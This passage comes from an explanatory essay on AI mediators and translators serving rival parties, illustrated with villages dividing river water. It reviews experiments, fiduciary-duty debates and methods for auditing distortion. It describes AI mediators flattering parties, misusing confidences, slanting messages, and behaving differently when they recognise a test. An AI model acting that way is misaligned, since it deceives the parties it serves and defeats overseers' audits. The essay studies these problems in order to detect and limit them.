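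The experiment, which used a small sample and an invented dispute, also found a side effect. The system expressed approval or validation in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the rate of the human mediators. Students who had talked to it then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than they had before, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the approval made students hold more firmly to their positions. New instructions to the system reduced the rate to 16.8%. A private interview meant to find out how much a party wants something can therefore also change how much they want it.

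The system knew nothing about the other roommates. Bergen and Kraus present this as an advantage because the system could interview everyone in a dispute at the same time. It also writes a report on each person for the human mediator who runs the later session. If the company on the river did this, each village would know only about its own interview, while the company would have reports on all ten. A mistake in a report could also mislead the mediator about what a village wants.

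### An offer after the deal

Yang and Nyarko tested a post-settlement mediator on 344 people recruited online in the United States. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web address by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They bargained by text chat, and either could make a binding offer. Each could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement, and both could earn the full amount.

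Half of the experiment ended there, but in the other half, GPT-4.1 read the agreement and the chat, then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It couldn't see their confidential instructions, but they could paste in whatever they liked. The model then used both interviews to write a new proposal, which replaced the original agreement only if both people accepted it.

Both accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs analysed. In nine pairs one person refused, and in one pair both did. The people who had a mediator were also more satisfied with the agreement they ended up with:

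| Average rating (1–7) | No mediator | AI mediator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| Other side seems satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The 95% interval for satisfaction with the agreement ran from 0.38 to 1.11.

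The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had any terms besides the price, and most of those terms just restated the price or who would own the address. Every proposal included other terms. Seventy covered when and how to pay, 65 covered the transfer and its fees, and 33 offered assurances about the address or related assets.

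Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that they tested one invented scenario with low stakes and short negotiations, and that they measured what people said about their agreements rather than what the agreements were worth. The two halves of the experiment also gained participants at different rates. Only the people with a mediator were interviewed, so some of their extra satisfaction could come from the attention, from a wish to please the researchers, or from hearing the offer described as a "win-win".

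### Better terms or deference

The high acceptance rate shows only that people thought the model routinely found agreements that helped at least one side and hurt neither, though Yang and Nyarko take it as a sign that the model did find them.

Many of the proposals were probably real improvements. A sale with no payment date has an obvious gap, and filling it can help both sides. People also didn't agree to everything the interviewer discussed with them. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but of the 105 people who took a clear position on it, only 29 wanted it without reservation.

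Participants may also have deferred to the AI. Before they started, they read that the researchers had designed it to find "win-win improvements", and they knew that their bonus depended on the price "and other terms". Someone whose deal covered only the price might well have accepted a page of other terms without deciding whether they were any good. People also judge the same terms more favourably when they come from a neutral third party than from the other side, according to research by Ross and Stillinger that Yang and Nyarko cite. If the added terms had solved many practical problems, the agreements might also have seemed easier to carry out, though ratings on that question were already near the top of the scale.

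Older software for improving finished deals had much less success. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved went on to improve them. Yang and Nyarko point out that such systems made people reopen the negotiation themselves, often with suggestions based on out-of-date preferences. With their own mediator, people only had to spend three minutes and answer yes or no. That makes any proposal easier to accept, even a bad one.

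Both explanations are probably partly right, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. A better test would score each agreement by what it was worth to each side, as Yang and Nyarko suggest, and slip in a few proposals that made one side slightly worse off. If people accepted those nearly as often as the others, deference would explain most of the acceptances.

The unchanged price is less reassuring than it looks, because a clause that makes the buyer pay the transfer fee moves money just as a higher price would. And because the model rarely changed the price, nobody learned whether people would have accepted a change that clearly favoured the other side.

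The villages would also lack the protection that made it safe for the buyers and sellers to confide in the mediator. The buyers and sellers had struck their first deal directly, so each could fall back on an agreement the mediator had no part in. The villages' first deal would go through the mediator too, so a company that wanted a particular outcome could push for a poor first agreement and then appear generous by improving it.

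### What a mediator needs to know

Telling the mediator less would be one way to limit this power, but Erdogan and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. They had AI models trade goods in 30 simulated markets, either by bargaining directly or through a mediator. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two sides' total gains, and both sides had to accept its proposal. In direct bargaining, all four models tested this way did better when they knew only which good the other side preferred than when they knew exactly how much it valued each. The mediator did best with the exact values, and came close to the highest possible total.

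A village example with values like those in the simulations shows why. The headwater village has three spare units of water, and the lower village has three spare sacks of grain. The headwater village values a unit of water at 45 and a sack of grain at 55. The lower village, which is desperate, values a unit of water at 95 and a sack of grain at 5.

| Trade | Headwater village gains | Lower village gains | Total |
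|---|---|---|---|
| Three units of water for three sacks | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| One unit of water for three sacks | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If the headwater village knows only that its neighbour prefers water, it may well suggest an even swap. If it knows how desperate its neighbour is, it can demand all three sacks for a single unit of water, and the lower village still gains by accepting. A mediator told to maximise the total gain would propose the even swap, which gives the headwater village a tenth of the benefit. A mediator told to make the gains as equal as possible would propose three sacks for one unit, which reduces the villages' combined gain by 100. When the mediator has exact values, the operator's choice of goal determines how much each village gains.

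When the simulated mediators had less information, they did worse than direct bargaining, in which the two sides could learn about each other as they talked. This is a good reason to tell a mediator everything, and it applies most to the villages, which can't talk directly.

But the comparison is rough because, as Erdogan and colleagues note, they changed the goal, the instructions and the procedure as well as who had the information. Exact information also sometimes helped direct bargaining. In a larger set of markets, it lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When there were ten goods to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with it. Above all, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. Real villages would have to decide whether to reveal them, and would have more reason to hesitate if the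 mediator could do more with the figures.

AI mediators also seem more likely than inexperienced human mediators to act on information about each side's priorities. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played online sellers in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about a refund, an apology and the two bad reviews they had given each other. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

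Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, sellers did better with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined gain also appeared larger in these disputes, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. About 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without agreement, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be chance. The human mediators were novices, and professionals might have done much better. Hale and Gratch also used another language model to identify both the emotions and the trade-offs.

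A helpful suggestion can reveal a secret. If the mediator proposes a refund in return for deleting the buyer's review, the buyer can guess that the seller cares about the review. To reveal nothing, the mediator would have to make the same proposal whatever the parties told it, so it could not use what they said to help them.

### Can a mediator be loyal to everyone?

Yang and Nyarko call their mediator an "information fiduciary". A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin extended the idea to online companies. Clients trust professionals with secrets, Balkin (2015) argues, because they depend on the professionals' skill, cannot monitor their work, and are invited to confide in them. Users of online services are in much the same position, so Balkin thinks the companies should owe them similar,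 though perhaps more limited, duties. Otherwise, a company owes its users only what its terms of service promise, and it may reserve the right to change those terms, as Balkin's blog Balkinization (2014) points out.

The villages fit this description better than most social media users do. But Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), doubt that the idea can work for large online companies, and several of their objections are relevant to the river case.

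Critics of imposing fiduciary duties toward users argue that a company cannot serve its users and its owners at once. The directors of a company such as Facebook already owe a duty to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Tuch answers that the company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Directors must also keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. Goldman Sachs manages more than a trillion dollars for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties, and no court has suggested that its directors' duty to shareholders weakens those duties.

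Tuch has the stronger legal argument here. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further, arguing that the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already contains a duty of loyalty over data.

But a company may have a legal duty and still have strong reasons to evade it. In *Symposium*, a summary of their case, Khan and Pozen point out that Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. Tuch replies that the law imposes fiduciary duties precisely because people are tempted to serve themselves, and accepts that strict duties might force companies to give up some income. Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force for a mediator that, like the one in their experiment, serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from what they reveal. But a company that kept ten villages'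 secrets from year to year could make a great deal of money from them, for example by selling them to someone who wanted to buy up farmland.

Khan and Pozen also say that doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook doesn't need to track people to connect them. Here a mediator is more like a doctor, because it can't look for a workable division without knowing what each village could accept. It no longer needs those figures once the villages have signed, so the same reasoning supports deleting them then.

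Consent is harder to establish. Khan and Pozen write that clients in traditional fiduciary relationships understand and approve the main terms, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests. Similarly, a village that agrees to a confidential interview may not realise that the system is also estimating how competitive it is. Khan and Pozen worry more broadly that a promise of loyalty distracts from a company's dominance. Even if the company on the river were perfectly loyal, it would still be the only channel of communication between the two sides.

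Most of this debate concerns conflicts between a company's users and its owners, but a mediator has another conflict even if it has no owner. Tuch acknowledges that a firm can face a clash of duties when it serves two clients with competing interests, and a mediator always does. When two villages divide 100 units of water, for example, the mediator cannot get the most for both.

A narrower duty might be possible, under which the mediator must never use a village's confidences against that village. The proposal of 70 and 30 would break this rule if the mediator chose it because the lower village had admitted it would settle for 25. Yang and Nyarko's mediator came close to following the rule, since it nearly always left the price alone and used what people told it to add other terms.

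Without a first deal to build on, the villages could agree in advance on a formula for dividing the water, based on something like population or past use. The mediator would use their minimums only to check whether both could accept the result. If the formula gave the headwater village 60 units and the lower village 40, a village that exaggerated its minimum would gain no water and could lose the agreement.

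## Whether the people who rely on the mediator can tell

A rule against using a village's secrets protects nobody if the mediator can break it unnoticed. Whether people notice depends on how much they can see. A villager sees only what their own side sends and receives. A bilingual checker, such as a trader who has lived in two villages, can compare some of the messages with their translations. An auditor has records of messages from many villages and may also be able to run experiments on the system.

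| | Villager | Bilingual checker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Only if it clashes with something they know | Yes, in any message they check | Yes, and whose words go missing most often |
| Slanted wording | May find the tone odd, but can't tell who is responsible | Sees single changes, but no consistent lean | Yes, with enough messages |
| Agenda setting | Sees the options on offer, but not the missing ones | Sees little more than the villager | Yes, with the discarded drafts or repeated runs |
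| Misuse of confidences | No | No | Perhaps, by changing a secret and running the negotiation again |

Agenda setting and misuse of confidences are the hardest to catch because every sentence can still be accurate. If the mediator proposes 70 units for the headwater village and 30 for the lower one because the lower village admitted in confidence that it would accept 25, the trader will find no error in the translation.

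### What one side notices

Villagers get some clues from the replies. If the mediator drops the condition from the lower village's offer, the headwater village may write back, "Thank you for giving up a fifth of your water." The lower village would realise at once that something had gone wrong. Ordinary conversation probably exposes many honest mistakes this way, but a mediator that dropped the condition on purpose could alter the reply too.

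Some evidence suggests that readers can spot most bad translations. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) examined 333 errors that evaluators had reported and judged 98% of them detectable from the translated text alone. But that figure excludes any errors that nobody reported, and people whose job is to evaluate a translation read it more suspiciously than people who just need the information.

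Ordinary readers did much worse in a study at a museum in Washington. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Visitors read her messages in Spanish and in English translation, then chose which of two pictures matched. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the floor.

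Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in a pilot test. Misleading translations led visitors without good Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but did not make them significantly less confident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such people rely on bad translations more because they cannot judge them than because they trust them. Nothing important was at stake, and only 63 of the visitors had no Spanish, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

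Telling people to be suspicious may not help if they have no original to compare with what they see. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a browser extension that replaces posts on the discussion site Reddit while leaving the rest of the page unchanged. Some of the 219 participants saw two real posts and others saw substitutes. Ratings of whether the content "seemed altered" did not differ significantly between the groups, even among people the researchers had warned about possible changes. The test used only two posts, both from a humour forum.

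Readers can sometimes tell that a text is one-sided. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker passed through a long chain of AI models. Readers of the original gave it 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, while readers of the final version gave it 4.46. But a reader who had only the final version could just as easily have blamed its author as the models. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries had the opposite effect, making polarised discussions look balanced.

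The most detailed evidence on whether people notice steering comes from a study of shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to promote. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that the system had promoted, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

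| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Listing some books first is the closest of these to agenda setting. Almost nobody identified it, though it also had little effect. Slanted descriptions were easier to spot, but only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot openly argued for certain books. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it favoured.

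Persuasion was less effective when it was concealed. Promoted books would have made up 20% of random choices. Arguing for them raised that share by about 41 percentage points, while arguing covertly raised it by about 21. A mediator that hides its persuasion may therefore have less influence.

Labels helped people detect the promotion but did not significantly reduce its effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias or its influence. Warning them before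 or after they wrote made no difference. Neither study involved a mediator between people, but both suggest that the villages could know about a slant and still be influenced by it.

### How many messages to check

Suppose the mediator distorts 5% of its renderings. The trader checks n messages chosen at random and recognises every distortion among them. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

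With 59 messages, this comes to just over 95%. The number rises quickly if distortions are rarer:

| Share of renderings distorted | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the trader overlooks half of the distortions, the 59 checks become 119.

Random checks are good at finding careless mistakes because these happen throughout the correspondence, but a company that wanted to cheat would alter only the messages that mattered most. If it changed one of 1,000 messages, the trader's 59 checks would have a 6% chance of including it. So the trader should check every final offer as well as a random sample. The company must not choose the sample or know in advance which messages are in it.

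An auditor cannot tell from one distortion which way the mediator leans. To find out, the auditor could score each message and its rendering from 0 to 1 for how strongly they favour releasing water, and call the difference the slant. If the average slant is 0.04 towards release, as in the earlier reservoir debate example, but individual slants have a standard deviation of 0.2, many renderings will lean away from release by chance.

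Statisticians usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and has an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real effect. The number of messages this takes is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.2}{0.04}\right)^2 = 14^2 = 196$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. In a conversation of 20 messages, chance alone would typically shift the measured average by 0.2/√20, or about 0.045, which is more than the slant itself. A test on that conversation would detect the slant only about 15% of the time, so even a trader who read it carefully would probably miss it.

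Halving the slant quadruples the number of messages needed to detect it. A slant of 0.01 takes 3,136 messages, yet in the reservoir debate a one-off shift of that size grew through repetition to 0.033. Showing that the mediator treats one village better than another is harder than detecting a single slant of the same size. If the villages' average slants differ by 0.04, the auditor needs 392 messages from each.

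These figures assume that the messages are independent. For example, 196 letters from an angry village about one broken sluice contain less information than 196 letters about different things. The scores must also be fair, or collecting more messages will make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

### Translating the message back

Villages without a trader can still try back-translation, in which a machine translates the translated message back into the sender's language. The lower village may then notice if the condition was left out. Physicians already use this method.

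Checking a translation by translating it back often fails when the same system translates in both directions. If the system always treats the lower village's verb for "come up" as meaning "march on", it will translate "march on" back into the same verb, and the lower village will see its own words return unchanged. Oksanen's paper on farm manuals cites early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect. A dishonest company could more easily have its system return the original message, which the system already has.

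Translating a text back with a different system can also hide errors. Oksanen (2026) tested this in *INVAR-Agri*, using operator manuals for agricultural machines with 5,332 errors planted in translations into 24 languages. Some errors turned "must" into "should", and others removed a "not" or a condition such as "after cleaning". A small language model translated the manuals back into English, and automatic rules, standing in for a human reader, checked whether each planted error was still visible. Oksanen also had the model compare each translation directly with the English text and report any differences. The model did both tasks before and after training on similar manuals.

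| Planted errors detected | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, all types except removed conditions | 87% | 67% |
| Back-translation, weakened obligations | 94% | 30% |
| Direct comparison, all types except removed conditions | 22% | 90% |
| Direct comparison, weakened obligations | 20% | 96% |
| Direct comparison, removed conditions | 3% | 97% |

Training made back-translation worse at revealing errors, probably because the model had learned what such manuals normally contain. When a translation weakened "must" to "should", the model tended to restore "must". Its standard quality scores rose at the same time, so a buyer who relied on them would have chosen the version that hid more errors. A back-translator trained on decades of river treaties might likewise restore the usual conditions to an offer when the translation had dropped them.

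Direct comparison did much better, including on the kind of omission that changed the lower village's offer. It was weaker on units, catching 62% of the errors. It also raised alerts on 3.4% of the unaltered passages, and when Oksanen checked alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false. A larger model might do better at both tasks, but for now someone who knows both languages has to read whatever the software flags.

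Another approach, tested by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) in *AskQE*, is to have a model write questions about the original text, then answer them once from the original and once from a back-translation. For the lower village's offer, one question might be "What must the upstream villages do in return?" If the back-translation contains no answer, the village knows what is missing. In a test on health information about COVID-19, the two sets of answers overlapped by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the translation contained only spelling mistakes, and by 0.50 when a phrase changed the meaning. Ki and colleagues assumed that a good back-translation system was unlikely to hide errors. They used Google Translate, a general system, and Oksanen's results suggest that the assumption is less safe for a specialised system.

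*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested ways to help English speakers decide whether Spanish translations were safe to share. Back-translations and tables of questions and answers both improved their decisions, but participants were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones.

That imbalance matters because back-translation is reassuring. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had people translate from English into Czech and Estonian, languages they did not know. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the result but did not improve it. A village that sees its own words come back intact will trust the mediator more, even if the translation is wrong.

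Back-translation may be most useful for deciding what the trader reads. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 passages translated into English from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 20% of passages with the most suspicious back-translations would have caught 67% of the major errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. A simpler score that didn't use back-translation caught slightly more major errors, 147 against 139. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so these figures may not hold for ordinary text.

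### Testing the system on purpose

An auditor can test the mediator without waiting for suspicious messages, by planting messages whose correct rendering the auditor already knows. For instance, the auditor could send 100 offers that each contain one condition and count how many of the conditions reach the recipients.

Some tests of this kind do not need a correct translation to compare against. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) describes one based on the idea that certain phrases should be translated the same way wherever they appear. If the translation of "the upper sluice gate" changes meaning between two messages, at least one version is probably wrong. Using 200 sentences from CNN, the test found 123 wrong translations by Google Translate and 142 by Bing. Both systems have changed a great deal since then, but the method does not depend on which system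 is tested.

An auditor could plant secrets to detect the misuse of confidences, which comparing messages with their renderings cannot reveal. Suppose the villages divide the water by an agreed formula that gives the lower village 40 units, and the auditor runs the same negotiation twice. In one run the lower village confides that it needs at least 25 units, and in the other that it needs at least 35. Since 40 units would meet either need, the proposal should not change. If the mediator offers the lower village 30 units in the first run and 40 in the second, it has used the secret against the village. Without such a formula the test is harder to interpret, because a mediator may have good reasons to change its proposal when it learns what a village needs.

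A cheaper check is to send the same message through several systems. The trader can then look more closely at the passages where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely the same biases when they edited posts. A second system from another company can expose tampering with the first system's output, but it may well share a bias that came from training.

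If the auditor can see the operator's instructions, removing them one at a time may show which one causes a slant, as it did with the guideline in Grok's instructions. The method can fail when either of two instructions would produce the slant alone, because removing just one changes nothing and the auditor may wrongly clear both. Testing every combination solves this, but 4 instructions have 16 combinations and 10 have 1,024. The method also cannot remove a habit that came from training. The company might show the auditor different instructions from the ones it uses, so the auditor needs to test the live service as well.

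Asking a model for its opinions is much easier, but it is a poor way to predict how the model will treat other people's words. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between models' stated opinions and the bias in their edits, so the opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). A model may answer a question about water rights carefully and still edit a complaint about them the way it usually edits complaints. A developer could also train a model to give balanced answers to political questions without changing how it edits.

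All these tests rely on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A model might recognise a test made up of a hundred tidy offers with one condition each, because they don't look much like real letters from angry farmers. Even if the model can't recognise a test, the operator can add software that does and changes the system's behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, with software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted.

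Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by hiding planted messages among ordinary ones, or by checking real messages after the mediator has delivered them. Checking delivered messages works only if the company cannot alter the records. Audits also work better if the company does not know who can check its work, so a trader may benefit from hiding their knowledge of a second language, as Joseph did in Genesis when he spoke to his brothers through an interpreter.

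### What counts as neutral

An auditor who measures slant needs to know what a rendering with no slant would look like, and often no such rendering exists. *Case Study* (Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of addressing a schoolteacher. "Ms." is polite in English, but its usual Japanese equivalent, "-san", would be disrespectful in place of "-sensei", the title for teachers. Hindi has different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, so a translator who reads only "aunt" has to guess or ask. A translator can replace an idiom with a similar idiom, a different idiom or a plain paraphrase, or leave it out and perhaps add another idiom elsewhere to keep the tone.

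Most users assume that a translation system passes on their meaning unchanged. Prabhumoye and colleagues argue that it should tell speakers when it has to choose between possible translations, and let them decide. The lower village could then say whether it meant to visit the sluice or raid it. This would not work for every choice of tone, because a letter involves too many for a villager to approve each one.

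Summaries leave even more room for choice, and researchers have compared them with different baselines. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the original text and found that models changed the framing, measured by shifts in sentiment, in about 22% of cases. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared models' summaries with human summaries of the same news articles and found that several large models framed the news more often than the human writers did. Human writers have their own slant, so this second baseline shows how far a model departs from common practice, which may not be neutral. Standard quality measures largely miss such shifts in framing.

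When a mediator changes what people think, there is no original to compare the result with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a fair procedure, the deliberative poll, as its baseline. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts with competing views and then answers the survey again. People who disagree about policy may still agree that this is a reasonable way to change one's mind. If a model moves opinions in the same direction as such a poll, that counts in its favour.

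The researchers had results from four American polls covering 65 policy proposals. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals, and their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The rest talked about travel, and the researchers found no such relationship among them.

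The match was only partial. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average views shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but hardly changed after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

The models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some of them much more accurate and enjoyable than others. People's ratings of a conversation were therefore a poor guide to its influence on them. Similarly, groups sharing out donations preferred having a facilitator that also shifted where the money went. The models' similar effects are another reason not to treat agreement between systems as proof of neutrality.

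Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll would. They also concede that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere". A model could also match the polls on most proposals and still push hard on the one its maker cared about. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference from the polls, especially any that would benefit the company.

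The benchmark tests conversations between one person and a model, so it provides little direct evidence about mediation. For the river, the auditor could use negotiations with several human interpreters as a comparable baseline for the machine's results. This would be expensive, and human interpreters are not neutral either, as hospital interpreters' habit of favouring their employer shows.

The villages could ask for equal treatment without first agreeing on what a neutral translation would be. An auditor could take the same threat, attribute it once to the headwater village and once to the lower village, and compare the two renderings. If the mediator softens only one, it is treating the villages unequally. The auditor could repeat the test in each village's language to see whether the mediator also treats the languages alike, but would need bilingual people to write threats of equal force.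 A mediator that softened everyone's threats by the same amount would pass, so the villages would still have to decide how much softening to accept.

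## Arrangements that reduce dependence on one mediator

A village that catches the mediator distorting its messages still has to complain through the mediator. Emerson's account of dependence suggests that the villages can either find another way to communicate or learn to need less help. They can also keep the mediator but let it make fewer decisions.

### A second mediator

Suppose a second company starts a service on the river, and every village divides its dealings equally between the two companies. Each pair of villages now has two equally short paths, one through each company, so each company scores half a point for each of the 45 pairs. The original mediator's betweenness falls from 45 to 22.5, and the new one's is also 22.5. Each village's constraint falls from 1.0 to 2 × 0.5², or 0.5.

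The villages can now leave a company that overcharges them. They can also send an important message through both companies so the recipient can compare the two translations. If only one contains the condition "if the villages upstream do the same", the recipient knows to ask about it. The recipient can't tell from two translations which mediator is wrong, but a third mediator would allow a majority vote. If three mediators each distort 5% of passages independently, at least two distort the same passage only about 0.7% of the time.

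A second company can make a village less dependent on the first even with a small share of the business. By Emerson's rule, a village depends less on a company when it can easily go elsewhere, and a village that already uses both services could move all its messages in a day. This is true even though sending the second company a tenth of its messages would only lower the village's constraint from 1 to 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A company with so little business could go bankrupt, so the villages may have to pay it to stay available, as a town pays for a fire brigade that is usually idle.

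Adding a second mediator also gives a second company the chance to learn the villages' secrets. A village could limit this by using the second company only for translation and confiding only in the first, or in neither.

### Mediators that make the same mistakes

How much protection the second mediator gives depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose each distorts a share p of passages, and the correlation between their distortions is ρ. The chance that both distort the same passage is

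$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two mediators each distort 5% of passages and their mistakes are independent, both will distort the same passage in 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8, the share rises to 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.0475, or about 4%.

| Correlation | Both distort the same passage | Share of the first mediator's distorted passages that the second also distorts |
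|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the two mediators' errors were independent, the second would correctly translate 95 of every 100 passages that the first distorted. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would correctly translate only 19. The villages would catch somewhat more than 19 of the distortions, because two mediators may distort the same passage in different ways, and comparing their versions would reveal the difference.

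A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the errors are correlated because the models have similar designs, learned from much the same text, and were pushed towards similar habits by training on human feedback.

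Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, though. If two people both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it does, their errors are identical, although neither made a mistake. Translation involves less of this kind of luck. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models seem to agree too much depends on what the researchers would count as independent, and on which models and questions they choose. Some passages are hard, and two human interpreters who had never met might both struggle with the verb that means "visit" or "raid".

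According to research discussed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models that share components are more likely to give correlated outputs. Two services on the river could have different names and prices but send every sentence to the same model. The villages should then count them as roughly one mediator when it comes to catching mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related work suggesting that when many organisations adopt one model, the same people tend to lose out everywhere. If the first service handles a village's language badly, the second probably would too.

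If every village sensibly picks the most accurate model, they may all pick the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared way of scoring people looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A less accurate second mediator can therefore be a better check if its errors are independent of the first's. If the first distorted 5% of passages and the second distorted 10% independently, both would distort the same passage 0.5% of the time, compared with about 4% for two mediators that each distorted 5% with a correlation of 0.8.

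Independence between companies matters too, because a shared model and a shared owner create different risks:

| What the two services share | Protection against translation errors | Protection against tampering by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Good | Good |
| The model | Poor | Good |
| The owner | Fair | Poor |

Using models from two different companies gives only moderate protection against errors, because such models often have similar biases. It also protects less against tampering if both companies earn a fee for every deal, since each then has a reason to make offers sound better than they are.

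### One mediator for each subject

The villages could instead divide the work by subject, with one system for floods and another for salt in the fields. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) favours this kind of arrangement over a single system for everything.

In their model, people start with private information and repeatedly average their own views with those of the people they listen to. An AI aggregator also averages people's views, and people give its output some weight in the next round. Everyone eventually settles on the same belief, which Acemoglu and colleagues compare with the one they would reach by pooling all their information perfectly.

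The paper then considers two groups and two subjects, where each group has information about only one subject. A local aggregator learns about a subject only from the group that knows it, and that group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both subjects.

The table applies their formulas to an example. One group is twice as large as the other, and people are three times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Each aggregator moves halfway towards people's current views in every round. Informed people give their local aggregator a weight of 0.3, and the others give it 0.1. The global aggregator learns equally from both groups, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.2. A value of 1 means the final belief fully reflects what the informed group knew, and 0 means it reflects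 none of it.

| | Subject the larger group knows | Subject the smaller group knows |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| One global aggregator | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.85 | 0.53 |

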